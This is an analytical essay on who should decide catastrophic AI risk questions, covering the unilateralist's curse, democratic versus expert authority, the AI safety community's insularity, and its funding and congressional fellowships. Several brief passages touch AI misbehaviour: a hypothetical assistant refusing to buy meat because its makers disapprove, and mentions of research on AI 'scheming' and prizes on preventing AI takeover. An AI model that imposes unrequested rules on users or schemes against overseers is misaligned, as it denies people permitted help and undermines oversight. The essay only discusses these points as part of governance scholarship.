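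Some critics argue that the wider public should judge what researchers of catastrophic risk recommend. They reason that which futures count as catastrophes, and which risks are worth running to avoid them, depend on what people value. They add that the researchers who shaped the field hold unusual values and that their ideas reach governments.

Bostrom's original definition of existential catastrophe depends on a choice of values. Under it, humanity would suffer such a catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for another billion years without much new technology, a future many people would welcome. Cremer and Kemp find a similar choice of values in advice about AI. Toby Ord judged AI the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, yet his policy recommendations favored research into safe versions of very advanced AI over stopping or delaying it. Someone with no stake in a high-technology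 future might have concluded that we shouldn't build very advanced AI at all.

Cremer and Kemp offer weaker evidence that these values are rare. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and another in which 90 per cent of 760 members of a transhumanist association were men. Neither survey measured what the public wants from the far future, and they acknowledge that we need much more work on this.

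Cremer and Kemp answer the objection that these scholars don't decide anything with three examples. A UN report on the organisation's future has taken up the idea of existential risk, Boris Johnson cited Ord while he was prime minister, and a think tank has passed the field's advice to the British government. These examples show influence, which the scholars sought, but they fall well short of rule by scholars, because Johnson was free to ignore Ord and voters could remove Johnson.

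Cremer and Kemp make a stronger argument about what governments might do in response to the threat of extinction. Fear of nuclear war led the United States to give the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons, and to keep far more information secret. A threat of extinction could justify much more extreme measures. Bostrom has discussed making everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, in case technology ever lets small groups destroy civilisation. Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to examine such policies first, partly because they think citizens would refuse to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a glorious future.

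In their *Science* article *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, question the experts' authority on different grounds. They oppose a narrowly technical approach to AI safety, according to Lazar's summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*. They argue that the risks of an AI system depend on the social and technical systems around it, so researchers should do more to study the two together. If a hospital buys a diagnostic program, the danger to patients depends partly on whether overworked doctors have time to check its answers. Engineers who understand the program may know little about the hospital. So even if we want experts to decide, Lazar and Nelson's argument gives us a reason to consult more kinds of expert.

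It also matters who defines the field. Simply defined, AI safety covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. But *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds that researchers and organisations tend to describe its goal in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems. Under that narrower description, someone who works on the hospital's problem today isn't doing AI safety and may struggle to get AI safety funding.

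### The unilateralist's curse

The complaint so far has been about fairness, but Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) give a reason for restraint that should move people who care only about results. In an auction, the person who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and so pays too much. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, they point out that something similar happens when any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, because the most optimistic of them decides for the rest. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

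Suppose several AI companies could each release a model that is in fact too dangerous to release. Each company honestly tries to judge whether releasing it would be good for the world, and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it would. If five companies judge independently, the chance that they all hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases the model is 41 per cent. With ten companies it is 65 per cent. In general, if n companies each have an independent chance p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one releases the model is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

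The companies in this example are not greedy or reckless, and each is right nine times out of ten. The danger comes entirely from the rule that one mistake is enough. Real companies also have a commercial reason to persuade themselves to release, which would raise p.

Something like this has happened on a small scale. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google researchers withheld the code for a technique that clones artistic styles, because people might use it to mislead viewers. Within 11 days someone else reproduced and published the technique. Publication may have done no harm, but it meant that Google could no longer prevent misuse by withholding its code.

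The calculation assumes that the actors judge independently. If ten companies fall into two camps whose members always agree, there are only two independent judgements, and the chance of a release drops from 65 per cent to 19 per cent. If all ten always agree, the chance is 10 per cent, the same as with one company.

That makes agreement sound reassuring, but it also weakens the most obvious remedy, requiring the companies to vote. The table shows the chance that the dangerous release goes ahead.

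| Number of companies | Independent, any one can act | Independent, a majority must agree | All think alike, under either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.015% | 10% |

A majority vote among ten independent judges is extremely safe because six of them would have to make the same mistake at once, but if all ten think alike, the vote is no safer than asking one of them. Most real groups fall between these extremes, and an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), cites a finding that some correlation between voters does not harm majority voting. The paper treats shared optimism as a separate problem, because if everyone's estimates are too optimistic, even a single actor may well go ahead with something terrible.

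This is why it matters whether people who work on AI safety reach their views independently. If they learned the same arguments from the same teachers, any one of them is less likely to break with the group, but their agreement is also weaker evidence that they are right.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who is acting for the common good, and who could act alone, should become less willing to do so, by enough that the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They suggest several ways to do this, since none works in every situation.

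People can pool their information and talk. If they can't, they can lower their own estimates, as sensible bidders do at auctions. Before acting alone, a person should ask what it would mean if everyone else had considered the same question and said no. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large the reduction should be in a simple case, where the value of the action and the error in each estimate both typically vary by about one unit. A lone actor should go ahead if their estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

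Or people can keep their opinions and let the group decide, which the three sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote or, if they can't communicate, imagine how a vote would go. One precedent is from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to a moratorium on research that combined DNA from different organisms. It held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar produced broad agreement on safety guidelines.

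The simplest rule is to give a vote to everyone able to take the step. Bostrom and colleagues see a problem with this, because people who thought the step was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to take it. A vote among companies able to build the most powerful AI, for example, would leave out everyone who decided against founding such a company. Bostrom and colleagues also describe a case in which two of three capable actors favour a step while almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. They say a vote of the millions might seem morally preferable, but they leave open the question of who should vote.

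The unilateralist's curse is therefore a weaker argument for democracy than it first appears, because undemocratic arrangements would also remove it. Bostrom and colleagues show that letting the tallest person decide would do so. Giving one company a monopoly on advanced AI would too, since one company makes the mistake only 10 per cent of the time. People who object to that monopoly must have another reason for wanting public control.

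The paper proposing the principle acknowledges that it would discourage some valuable dissent, since much of what we now regard as progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, and argues that conformity, loyalty and punishment already restrain dissenters more than enough. Commenters replied that Ellsberg's colleagues were hardly impartial judges of the common good, and that new technology makes one person's mistake harder to reverse. One commenter thought the curse applied especially well to effective altruists, because it assumes that actors share a goal but disagree about the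 facts.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, draws a more useful distinction between decisions that others will check and decisions that they won't. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch such problems. A society with these checks can tolerate many optimists. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where checks are missing, which tends to be the case with rare disasters, badly regulated industries and new technologies. He puts future AI in all three categories. His argument weakens as regulators introduce checks, but until they do, an AI company can't rely on others to catch its mistakes as the chemist can.

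### Does democracy decide better?

People who want to "democratise AI" often mean different things. Seger and colleagues distinguish wider use, wider participation in development, wider sharing of profits, and public influence over how AI is governed. A company that lets anyone download its model widens use and participation in development, but it may do so without consulting anyone. Only public influence over governance gives the public a say in whether the model should be released.

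One defence of public control is that it leads to better decisions, and another is that people are owed a say even if it doesn't. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, test both against epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. They ask who should choose the rules for an AI system's behaviour, which is a narrower question than whether anyone should build it, but much of their reasoning applies to both.

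People might decide better than experts because they know their own interests. Experts also have biases, and a group that takes part in a decision is unlikely to put itself at a disadvantage. Steingrüber and Baum reply that defenders of democracy have to show that experts do worse and account for cases in which voters seem to choose against their own interests.

The other version relies on the number of people who decide. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of choosing the better of two options, and judge independently, a majority of them will be right about 98 per cent of the time. The theorem is the favourable counterpart of the unilateralist's curse, because in a vote errors cancel out, whereas under the curse the worst error determines the outcome. But if each person has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2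 per cent of the time. The theorem also doesn't help us choose between the public and the experts, because the experts can hold a vote too.

Cremer and Kemp rely on a different result, that a diverse group can solve problems more accurately than a less diverse group whose members are individually better. They add that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely. This is encouraging, but voters can see a famine, and they may not be able to see the danger from a new kind of AI system. Cremer and Kemp also note that many people consider the public far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. If those people are right, voters can also do serious harm by being too cautious.

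The "decides better" defence is weak for technical findings and much stronger for choices about which risks are worth taking. I wouldn't expect 101 randomly chosen citizens to detect a hidden flaw in an AI system by voting. But experts in machine learning have no special training in deciding how much risk other people should bear, such as whether to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster for the sake of cheaper medicine.

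### Are people owed a say?

The second defence starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree deeply about right and wrong, and nobody can prove whose values an AI system should follow. Steingrüber and Baum call this a "justificatory gap". Supporters of democratic decision-making hope to fill it by giving everyone a part in the decision, which would make the result legitimate.

Imagine that your AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its makers disapprove. They have imposed their values on you. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising complaint here is about coercion, and they list what a democrat must establish to make it stick:

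- An AI system's rules can coerce the people who use it.
- That coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic procedure could justify it.
- Rule by experts could not prevent it.

Each of these arguments has difficulties. If you can easily switch to another assistant, or walk to the butcher, nobody has coerced you. An epistocrat could therefore answer the complaint about coercion by keeping several differently designed systems on the market. Democrats also have to justify their procedure, since someone may reasonably reject its rules. And if they include only what everybody accepts, they may have too little to govern an AI system.

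Switching to a competitor lets people avoid a shopping assistant they dislike, but it doesn't protect them from a disaster that a company's model causes. The company holds a power over them that they can't refuse. This is closer to what Lechterman means by domination than to coercion, because they can still do as they like until the disaster happens. The "owed a say" defence is therefore stronger for decisions about extreme risk than for decisions about a chatbot's everyday manners.

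An epistocrat could also reply that experts could use a decision rule designed for moral uncertainty instead of asking everyone. MacAskill, Ord and the philosopher Krister Bykvist have proposed one that weights each moral theory by its plausibility, then chooses the action with the best weighted score. Cremer and Kemp observe that such methods tend to favour total utilitarianism once very large future populations are counted. So a rule meant to treat rival views fairly could still let one of them determine the decision, for the same reason that 10²⁴ future lives outweigh everything else in longtermist calculations.

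Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts alone or the public alone may not be enough, and favour combining the two, with safeguards against AI monopolies. That seems right, but it offers little support for the authority of private funders and companies. Epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, needs some way of finding out who knows most. Donors to AI safety have influence because they have money, and company founders because they started companies. Some of them may know a great deal, but no test of knowledge gave them their influence, so a supporter of epistocracy should object to it almost as much as a democrat does.

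### What defenders can say

The simplest reply to these objections is that advocates don't make the decisions. A minister can reject a researcher's advice, and voters can remove the minister. Democracies depend on people with strong opinions trying to convince others, and it would be odd to silence those who have thought hardest about AI. I think this reply succeeds completely for arguments and books, but it is less convincing when money determines which arguments a minister hears.

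Defenders can add that every interest group lobbies. AI companies have enormous sums at stake, and if donors who worry about catastrophe withdrew, the companies would face less opposition and the public would be no better represented. This is a strong reply, and Lechterman's allowance for counteracting powerful forces supports it. But while it justifies matching the companies' influence, it doesn't entitle anyone to decide the matter if they win.

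A deeper reply is that future people have no vote. Lechterman mentions a common intuition that people should have power over a decision in proportion to how much it affects them. If so, and if AI could end or ruin human history, then nearly everyone with a claim to be heard has not been born yet. On this view, today's voters are a tiny, self-interested minority, and longtermists are at least trying to represent everyone else.

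Anyone can claim to speak for the unborn, though, and the unborn can't correct them. Cremer and Kemp would ask which future people we have in mind, since a transhumanist and a farmer may picture very different descendants. The argument does show that a majority of the living isn't automatically entitled to run any risk it likes. It supports giving the future some formal protection, perhaps through a constitutional rule or an official trustee whom the public can remove, but it doesn't give any group the right to appoint itself as that trustee.

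Finally, elected governments can neglect a risk. Armstrong notes that the worst disasters happen so rarely that societies forget to prepare for them, and that governments in the 1920s had no effective way to deal with lead in petrol. If a few private people see such a danger early, waiting for permission could be disastrous. This is the best argument for what effective altruists did in the 2010s, when they paid for research on AI risk that hardly anyone else would fund.

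The argument justifies some actions much better than others. Someone who sees that the dam is cracking should warn people, and should pay for an engineer if the council won't. But that doesn't give them the right to build a second dam upstream because they trust themselves to build it better.

### Persuasion, money and ownership

Persuasion is the easiest form of influence to defend, because it works only if the listener agrees. It can still go wrong if one small group supplies all the experts, but the remedy is to hear from more people.

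Money is harder to judge, because a donor can pay for the researchers, the think tank and the conference, and the public may never learn which ideas went without funding. Lechterman's complaint about unequal voices applies here, but the complaint about imposed danger mostly doesn't, because elected officials still make the final decision. Reich's standard is sensible in this case. A grant is less objectionable the more the public can inspect and reject what it leads to.

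Where the law allows it, people who own or run an AI company can train and release a system that affects everyone else without having to convince anybody outside the company. The objection about authority is strongest in this case, and it applies equally to executives who have never heard of effective altruism. The unilateralist's curse also applies most directly here, because it concerns people who can act alone.

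A donor who helps to start a new AI company uses money to create that kind of power. Suppose five companies already exist, each with the 10 per cent chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model. Adding a sixth that is just as careful raises the overall chance from 41 to 47 per cent. The founders may answer that their example will make the others more careful. That is possible, but to keep the overall chance from rising, they would have to bring the chance of error at each of the six companies down to about 8.4 per cent. Whether they can expect to do so is another private judgement, likely to be made by the people most optimistic about the new company.

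## Studies of how the AI safety community forms its beliefs

Agreement among AI safety researchers deserves more weight the more independently they reached it. Scholars have interviewed them, studied their forums and mapped who writes papers with whom. There is good evidence that the community is close-knit, but much weaker evidence that this has led it into error.

### How ideas and people circulate

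*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct study of how the AI safety community forms its beliefs. Ahmed and colleagues argue that people drawn to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They also argue that the community's recruiting and research reinforce each other.

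They open with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of what she is learning to build. She joins a campus group that reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, discovers online forums about AI and the future, and decides to make AI risk her career. She takes a job building language models and spends her spare time reading safety papers from the forums. Nobody has deceived her, but the people who convinced her that the problem matters also supply much of what she reads about it, and she may seldom meet a well-informed person who disagrees.

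Ahmed and colleagues describe four sites where ideas develop and spread, starting with forums and career advice, which bring people in. Forums can also influence whose views carry weight. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a piece of journalism in Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, reports that the AI Alignment Forum admits authors only once they have earned "significant trust" from existing members. Working professionally on alignment (making AI act in accordance with human values) isn't enough. Newcomers can earn that trust by posting plenty of good material on LessWrong, the larger forum that the Alignment Forum grew out of.

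A forecast such as Karnofsky's 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within twenty years is easy to repeat without the reasoning behind it. Someone in the community who hears the figure from six people may treat it as six independent estimates.

Research papers often circulate on preprint servers and forums before they pass peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time in AI.

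The last place where the community forms its beliefs is prize competitions, in which a sponsor chooses the question. A prize for the best way to prevent an AI takeover will attract clever proposals but few essays arguing that people are wrong to worry about takeover, though a sponsor could just as easily offer a prize for criticism.

According to *The Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Princeton SPIA's announcement of a talk by Ahmed, members of the AI safety community take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which keeps the community involved in debates about AI worldwide.

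This is a persuasive account of how beliefs spread, but it can't show that AI safety is unusually inward-looking, because Ahmed and colleagues deliberately describe only that community and not parallel ones. Economics students, for example, also learn from people who choose their reading, set their exams and later review their papers.

### Self-taught experts

In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) compare causes rather than communities. They combined three research projects, with 60 interviews on neglected tropical diseases, 96 on cultured meat (meat grown from animal cells), and 61 on effective altruism, existential risk and transhumanism (the project of fundamentally changing the human condition through technology). They conclude that effective altruists gain standing largely by claiming technical expertise,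 often in fields where they have no training.

Campaigners had used the label "neglected" to distinguish certain tropical diseases from HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, which attracted more money. In 2015 Max Dalton, who later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, put both groups into one calculation because he considered all of them underfunded. He had studied philosophy, politics and economics and had never worked on these diseases. He had replaced the specialists' definition with his own, although his question is a reasonable one for a donor who wants to know where the next dollar will do the most good. One interviewee said that the movement's main advocates had no professional background in their causes, and that "everybody is self-taught".

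Self-taught people can do good work if somebody is able to correct them. In 2012 Giving What We Can revised its estimate for deworming pills after significant errors were found in the published figures it had relied on. Scientists and company founders in cultured meat were also able to challenge effective altruists, and some did. One complained about people "sitting in a room and deciding unilaterally" how to spend money in a field they didn't know. Another disliked the movement's dogmatism but welcomed its funding.

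AI safety had no body of specialists to appeal to. In 2011 Karnofsky declined to recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI risk organisation. He said he gave his intuitions little weight because he knew so little about AI, and that few of the people who should have known more than he did endorsed MIRI's mission. A few years later he decided that no academic field contained the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. Open Philanthropy reversed the decision on MIRI.

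Karnofsky first treated the silence of outside experts as evidence against MIRI, and then stopped regarding the outsiders as experts on the subject. This change in his reasoning matters more than the grant, because a community that believes it contains the only experts loses an easy way to discover that it's wrong. He may well have been right about the outsiders, though. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed this research as "very fringe", so few of them can have examined it carefully.

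The interviews also suggest that people don't simply follow their friends, since for some of them joining meant going against their own profession. A computer science student told Taillandier and colleagues that he had resisted the arguments about AI because they conflicted with what he knew of machine learning. Population ethics, the study of how to value future lives, changed his mind. A professor said he stayed away from AI safety partly because he would lose his funding. But the main round of AI interviews ended in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared, and joining has since become much more respectable. Applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years.

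### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who make a far bigger claim about where these beliefs come from, coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism, singularitarianism and modern cosmism are closely related to transhumanism, and their followers look forward to superintelligent machines or the settlement of space. Rationalism here means the movement around LessWrong.

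Gebru and Torres argue that these movements form a single bundle that motivates much of the drive to build AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, traces the underlying values to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and says that eugenicists' racism, classism and ableism remain widespread among people building AGI. The argument depends on a distinction between two waves of eugenics, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises. The first eugenicists tried to control who had children. A second wave emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within a generation. Its supporters say they reject the old prejudices, but Gebru and Torres doubt this, and present the TESCREAL movements as examples of the second wave.

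AI safety and effective altruism have historical links to transhumanism. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, have both called themselves transhumanists. A researcher at Bostrom's Oxford institute described effective altruism to Taillandier and colleagues as "the continuation of transhumanism in a much wider sense".

It is harder to show that an idea is prejudiced now than to trace its origins. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed correlation and regression while promoting eugenics, but using regression in a vaccine trial doesn't make the trial racist. An idea's origins are a good reason to look for old prejudices in it, for instance in its definition of intelligence, but they don't prove that the prejudices are still there.

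The most common objection to the TESCREAL thesis is that the acronym lumps together people who disagree. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said he has never met a cosmist. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, report that researchers inside and outside the field criticize the thesis for conflating distinct ideas. Those researchers add that worrying about an AI catastrophe can be legitimate whatever else the people who first worried about it believed.

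The label TESCREAL covers both people who want AGI as soon as possible and people who would stop anyone from building it. Torres defends the grouping by saying that effective altruists and the accelerationists who oppose them have "more or less identical" visions of the future. But a government deciding whether to allow the next model needs to know what the two groups disagree about, even if their hopes for the distant future are alike.

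In its guide to Gebru and Torres's paper, Globaia points out that not everyone associated with these ideologies believes everything in them, and that the thesis is about the ideologies driving the race to AGI. This makes the thesis fairer to individuals but harder to test. A historical argument like the paper's can't settle whether people who hold one of the seven views are much more likely than their colleagues to hold the others, but a survey could check.

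### Where the field draws its boundary

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini contrast a broad definition of the field with its usual focus on future catastrophes. They think that many safety researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but that these researchers often treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal.

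How a field is defined influences what its members read, whom they work with and whom they regard as experts. It can also create an artificial consensus. If researchers who study biased software don't count as working on AI safety, a member can truthfully report that almost everybody in AI safety takes catastrophe seriously. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend the broad definition of AI safety, so that each effort to reduce harm competes on its merits.

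Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics research. They collected 6,442 papers in the two fields from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keywords, and counted how often authors worked with people from their own field. They also counted how often papers that share an author came from the same field.

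| Links within the same camp | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Between co-authors | 73.5% | 68.2% |
| Between papers that share an author | 46.5% | 61.6% |

AI safety research is slightly more insular than AI ethics research when measured by co-authors, but ethics is clearly more insular when measured by papers. Very little work connects the two fields, and 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections.

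These figures are evidence against the idea that safety researchers are unusually isolated, at least in mainstream academic publishing. They are weaker evidence about effective altruism, because Roytburg and Miller looked only at conference proceedings, which left out preprints and the forums where much of the movement's thinking appears. Their keyword search also included safety researchers with no connection to the movement.

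### The charge of insularity

Transformer's reporting covers what the conference data can't. Krueger collected the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in ordinary machine learning venues. Some said they didn't know how to write such papers or were too busy. Others said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, which is a clear admission of insularity.

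Many newcomers to AI safety take up mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations turn inputs into outputs. According to the reporting, researchers in natural language processing, an older field that works on the same models, complain that these newcomers keep reinventing existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences and journals. Dan Hendrycks, himself a safety researcher, calls the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blames the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. His criticism supports the charge that a few people set the field's agenda, but it also shows that insiders publicly attack fashionable ideas.

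Some biases in the field may understate the danger of AI. An anonymous former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides, though one source can't establish a company's policy.

*EA Safety* (2026), by Venkatesh Rao, a blogger with many friends in the movement, is commentary rather than reporting. He says its members express uncertainty well within a model but are bad at doubting the model itself. In his view, they readily lower their confidence from 80 per cent to 60, but find it much harder to admit that another discipline or moral tradition may capture something their framework can't represent.

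The interviews only partly support Rao's criticism. One donor told Taillandier and colleagues that the expected values in longtermist arguments were "kind of like magic numbers", which clearly expresses doubt about the model. Open Philanthropy also adopted "worldview diversification", a policy of dividing its giving among different moral outlooks. But Rao also counts the question of who is entitled to set priorities among the movement's protected assumptions. His criticism is stronger here, because a funder that divides its money among several worldviews still chooses the worldviews.

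### Does closeness make a belief unreliable?

Suppose you have no idea whether the answer to a question about AI is yes or no, and you ask ten researchers who each have a 70 per cent chance of being right. If they judge independently and all say yes, the odds that they're right are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. If nine of them copied the tenth, the odds are only 7 to 3. The nine copied opinions add no evidence, but the answer is still 70 per cent likely to be correct, so it would be wrong to reject it because of how it spread.

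The real community is somewhere in between. A forum post, *aog's Shortform*, describes two especially influential clusters. One includes MIRI, LessWrong and PauseAI, and wants to pause or stop AI development. The other includes Anthropic and the research groups Redwood and METR, and concentrates on practical safety techniques. If everyone within a cluster thinks alike but the clusters judge separately, the odds that they are right when they agree are 49 to 9, a probability of about 84 per cent. The clusters disagree about whether to stop building advanced AI, so nobody can cite a consensus on that question.

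Selection can weaken agreement as evidence more than copying does. If 100 students hear the case for AI risk and only the 20 who find it convincing enter the field, everyone in the field will agree with it, even if the argument is terrible. To learn anything from that agreement, we would have to know whether the other 80 turned away because they saw a flaw in the argument or for an unrelated reason, such as exams.

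The critics may also have formed their beliefs among like-minded colleagues. Ahmed's paper and Gebru and Torres's appeared in the same special issue of the journal *First Monday*, and the issue's editors joined Ahmed and Torres for an interview in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Ethics researchers also mostly write papers with one another. Anyone who dismisses a belief because it spread this way would have to dismiss much of the criticism too.

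Close-knit groups have sometimes been right when everyone else was wrong. In the 2000s a small circle of researchers kept working on neural networks after most of their colleagues had lost interest, and today's AI grew out of that work. According to the shortform post, such groups make new ideas more likely because people with a shared framework can pursue thoughts that would seem odd to outsiders.

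Transformer cites a paper that compares research on "scheming" by AI systems with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The paper warns that a small, tight-knit group of researchers who already fear powerful AI may over-interpret what they see. One of the ape researchers, the psychologist Herbert Terrace, was able to correct this kind of mistake because he had recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim. When he reviewed them, he found that Nim was largely imitating his trainers.

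Independent checking matters more than whether researchers are friends. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers citing it has an upper limit of 27.8 per cent.

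That conclusion is too strong for ten papers and one coder. A new paper is unlikely to cite a replication of its own results, so ten new chemistry papers might also score zero. A more informative study would check whether anyone has repeated the work in papers that are several years old, using the same rules for AI safety and for other fields.

### Better comparisons

Interviews can reveal reasons that nobody writes down, such as a professor's fear for his funding, but they are poor at showing how common those reasons are. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews that includes questions about the movement's mistakes, reports its counts as minimums. If five people raise a point, at least five hold it, because the interviewer didn't ask everyone about every topic. Forum posts and published papers record what people said in public, but not what they decided not to post or whether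 anyone would have listened.

To find out whether the community is less reliable than others, researchers would have to compare it with fields that are also small, specialised and worried about their subject, such as volcanology or the study of pandemics. They could give the same anonymised papers to reviewers inside and outside each field. If AI safety reviewers were much more lenient than outsiders towards weak papers with alarming conclusions, and volcanologists were not in their own field, that would support the charge of groupthink.

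Researchers could also interview students who have not yet encountered the arguments about AI, and interview them again two years later. Agreement among those who stay should count for very little if those who turn away have usually understood the case and found a fault in it, but for more if most of them preferred another career.

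## Funding and staffing records, and what they show about influence

Grant databases, staff lists and lobbying disclosures make it fairly easy to find out who funds work on AI risk and where the people funded end up working. They are much less useful for judging whether the money changed anyone's decisions, though politicians and journalists have drawn strong conclusions from them.

### Who pays for AI safety

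Coefficient Giving is by far the largest private funder of AI safety, and its spending is rising fast. The table gives the figures from *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, an update by the head of its work in those areas.

| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected | over $150 million so far |

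In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals cover technical research, security and "fieldbuilding", which means recruiting and training people. Coefficient doesn't mention policy grants, so the totals may exclude the grants that worry critics most.

Figures for earlier years come from outsiders. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, repeats an estimate from the LessWrong forum that Coefficient spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. The same estimate puts its AI safety spending up to the end of 2024 at $336 million, about 12 per cent of everything it had given away. The $46 million for 2023 and the $168 million for 2024 may count different things. The sixfold rise between 2024 and 2026 is more reliable because Coefficient produced both numbers.

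Coefficient also decides faster than it used to. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. It also gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, to a new research organisation called Resolution. Coefficient is hurrying because transformative AI may arrive within a few years and organisations need time to hire. That makes sense if the forecast is right, but the approval process also lets two people commit millions of dollars to a line of research without asking anyone outside the foundation.

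Coefficient supplied around 70 per cent of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025, according to rough public estimates. The other funders are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, directed about $60 million to AI safety that year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants.

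Foundations with other concerns about AI also give money. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes a round that includes $3 million for a project on how communities can have a voice in creating and using AI. Coefficient's grant to Resolution was almost nine times as large as that whole round, though the round was not a full year's giving.

Groups can also reach officials by means other than money. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, note that the AI ethics movement, which concentrates on problems such as bias and discrimination, had unusual success in getting governments' attention. The great majority of official documents on AI strategy include long passages on ethics. Comparing the two camps' budgets would not have revealed this influence.

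### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised where they worked. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading Congress's inquiry into AI regulation, and each of his three main allies in that work had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal had one who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two congressional committees that help write AI rules. This was legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people on loan to the government.

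The Horizon Institute for Public Service places some of these fellows. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $2.9 million in early money from Open Philanthropy, $11.8 million from Good Ventures, and more than 150 people placed. Stipends of $113,000 for a class of 27 fellows cost about $3 million a year. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) invited students to apply to the programme for placements of up to two years, starting in 2027. A similar programme, TechCongress, placed its sixteenth group, of 15 technologists, in Congress in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*.

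Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls the Horizon placements a conflict of interest because fellows may write rules that matter to the people who pay them. Horizon replies that it has no policy goals and doesn't screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Both could be right, because a programme that doesn't screen for ideology can still attract people who already worry about AI catastrophe.

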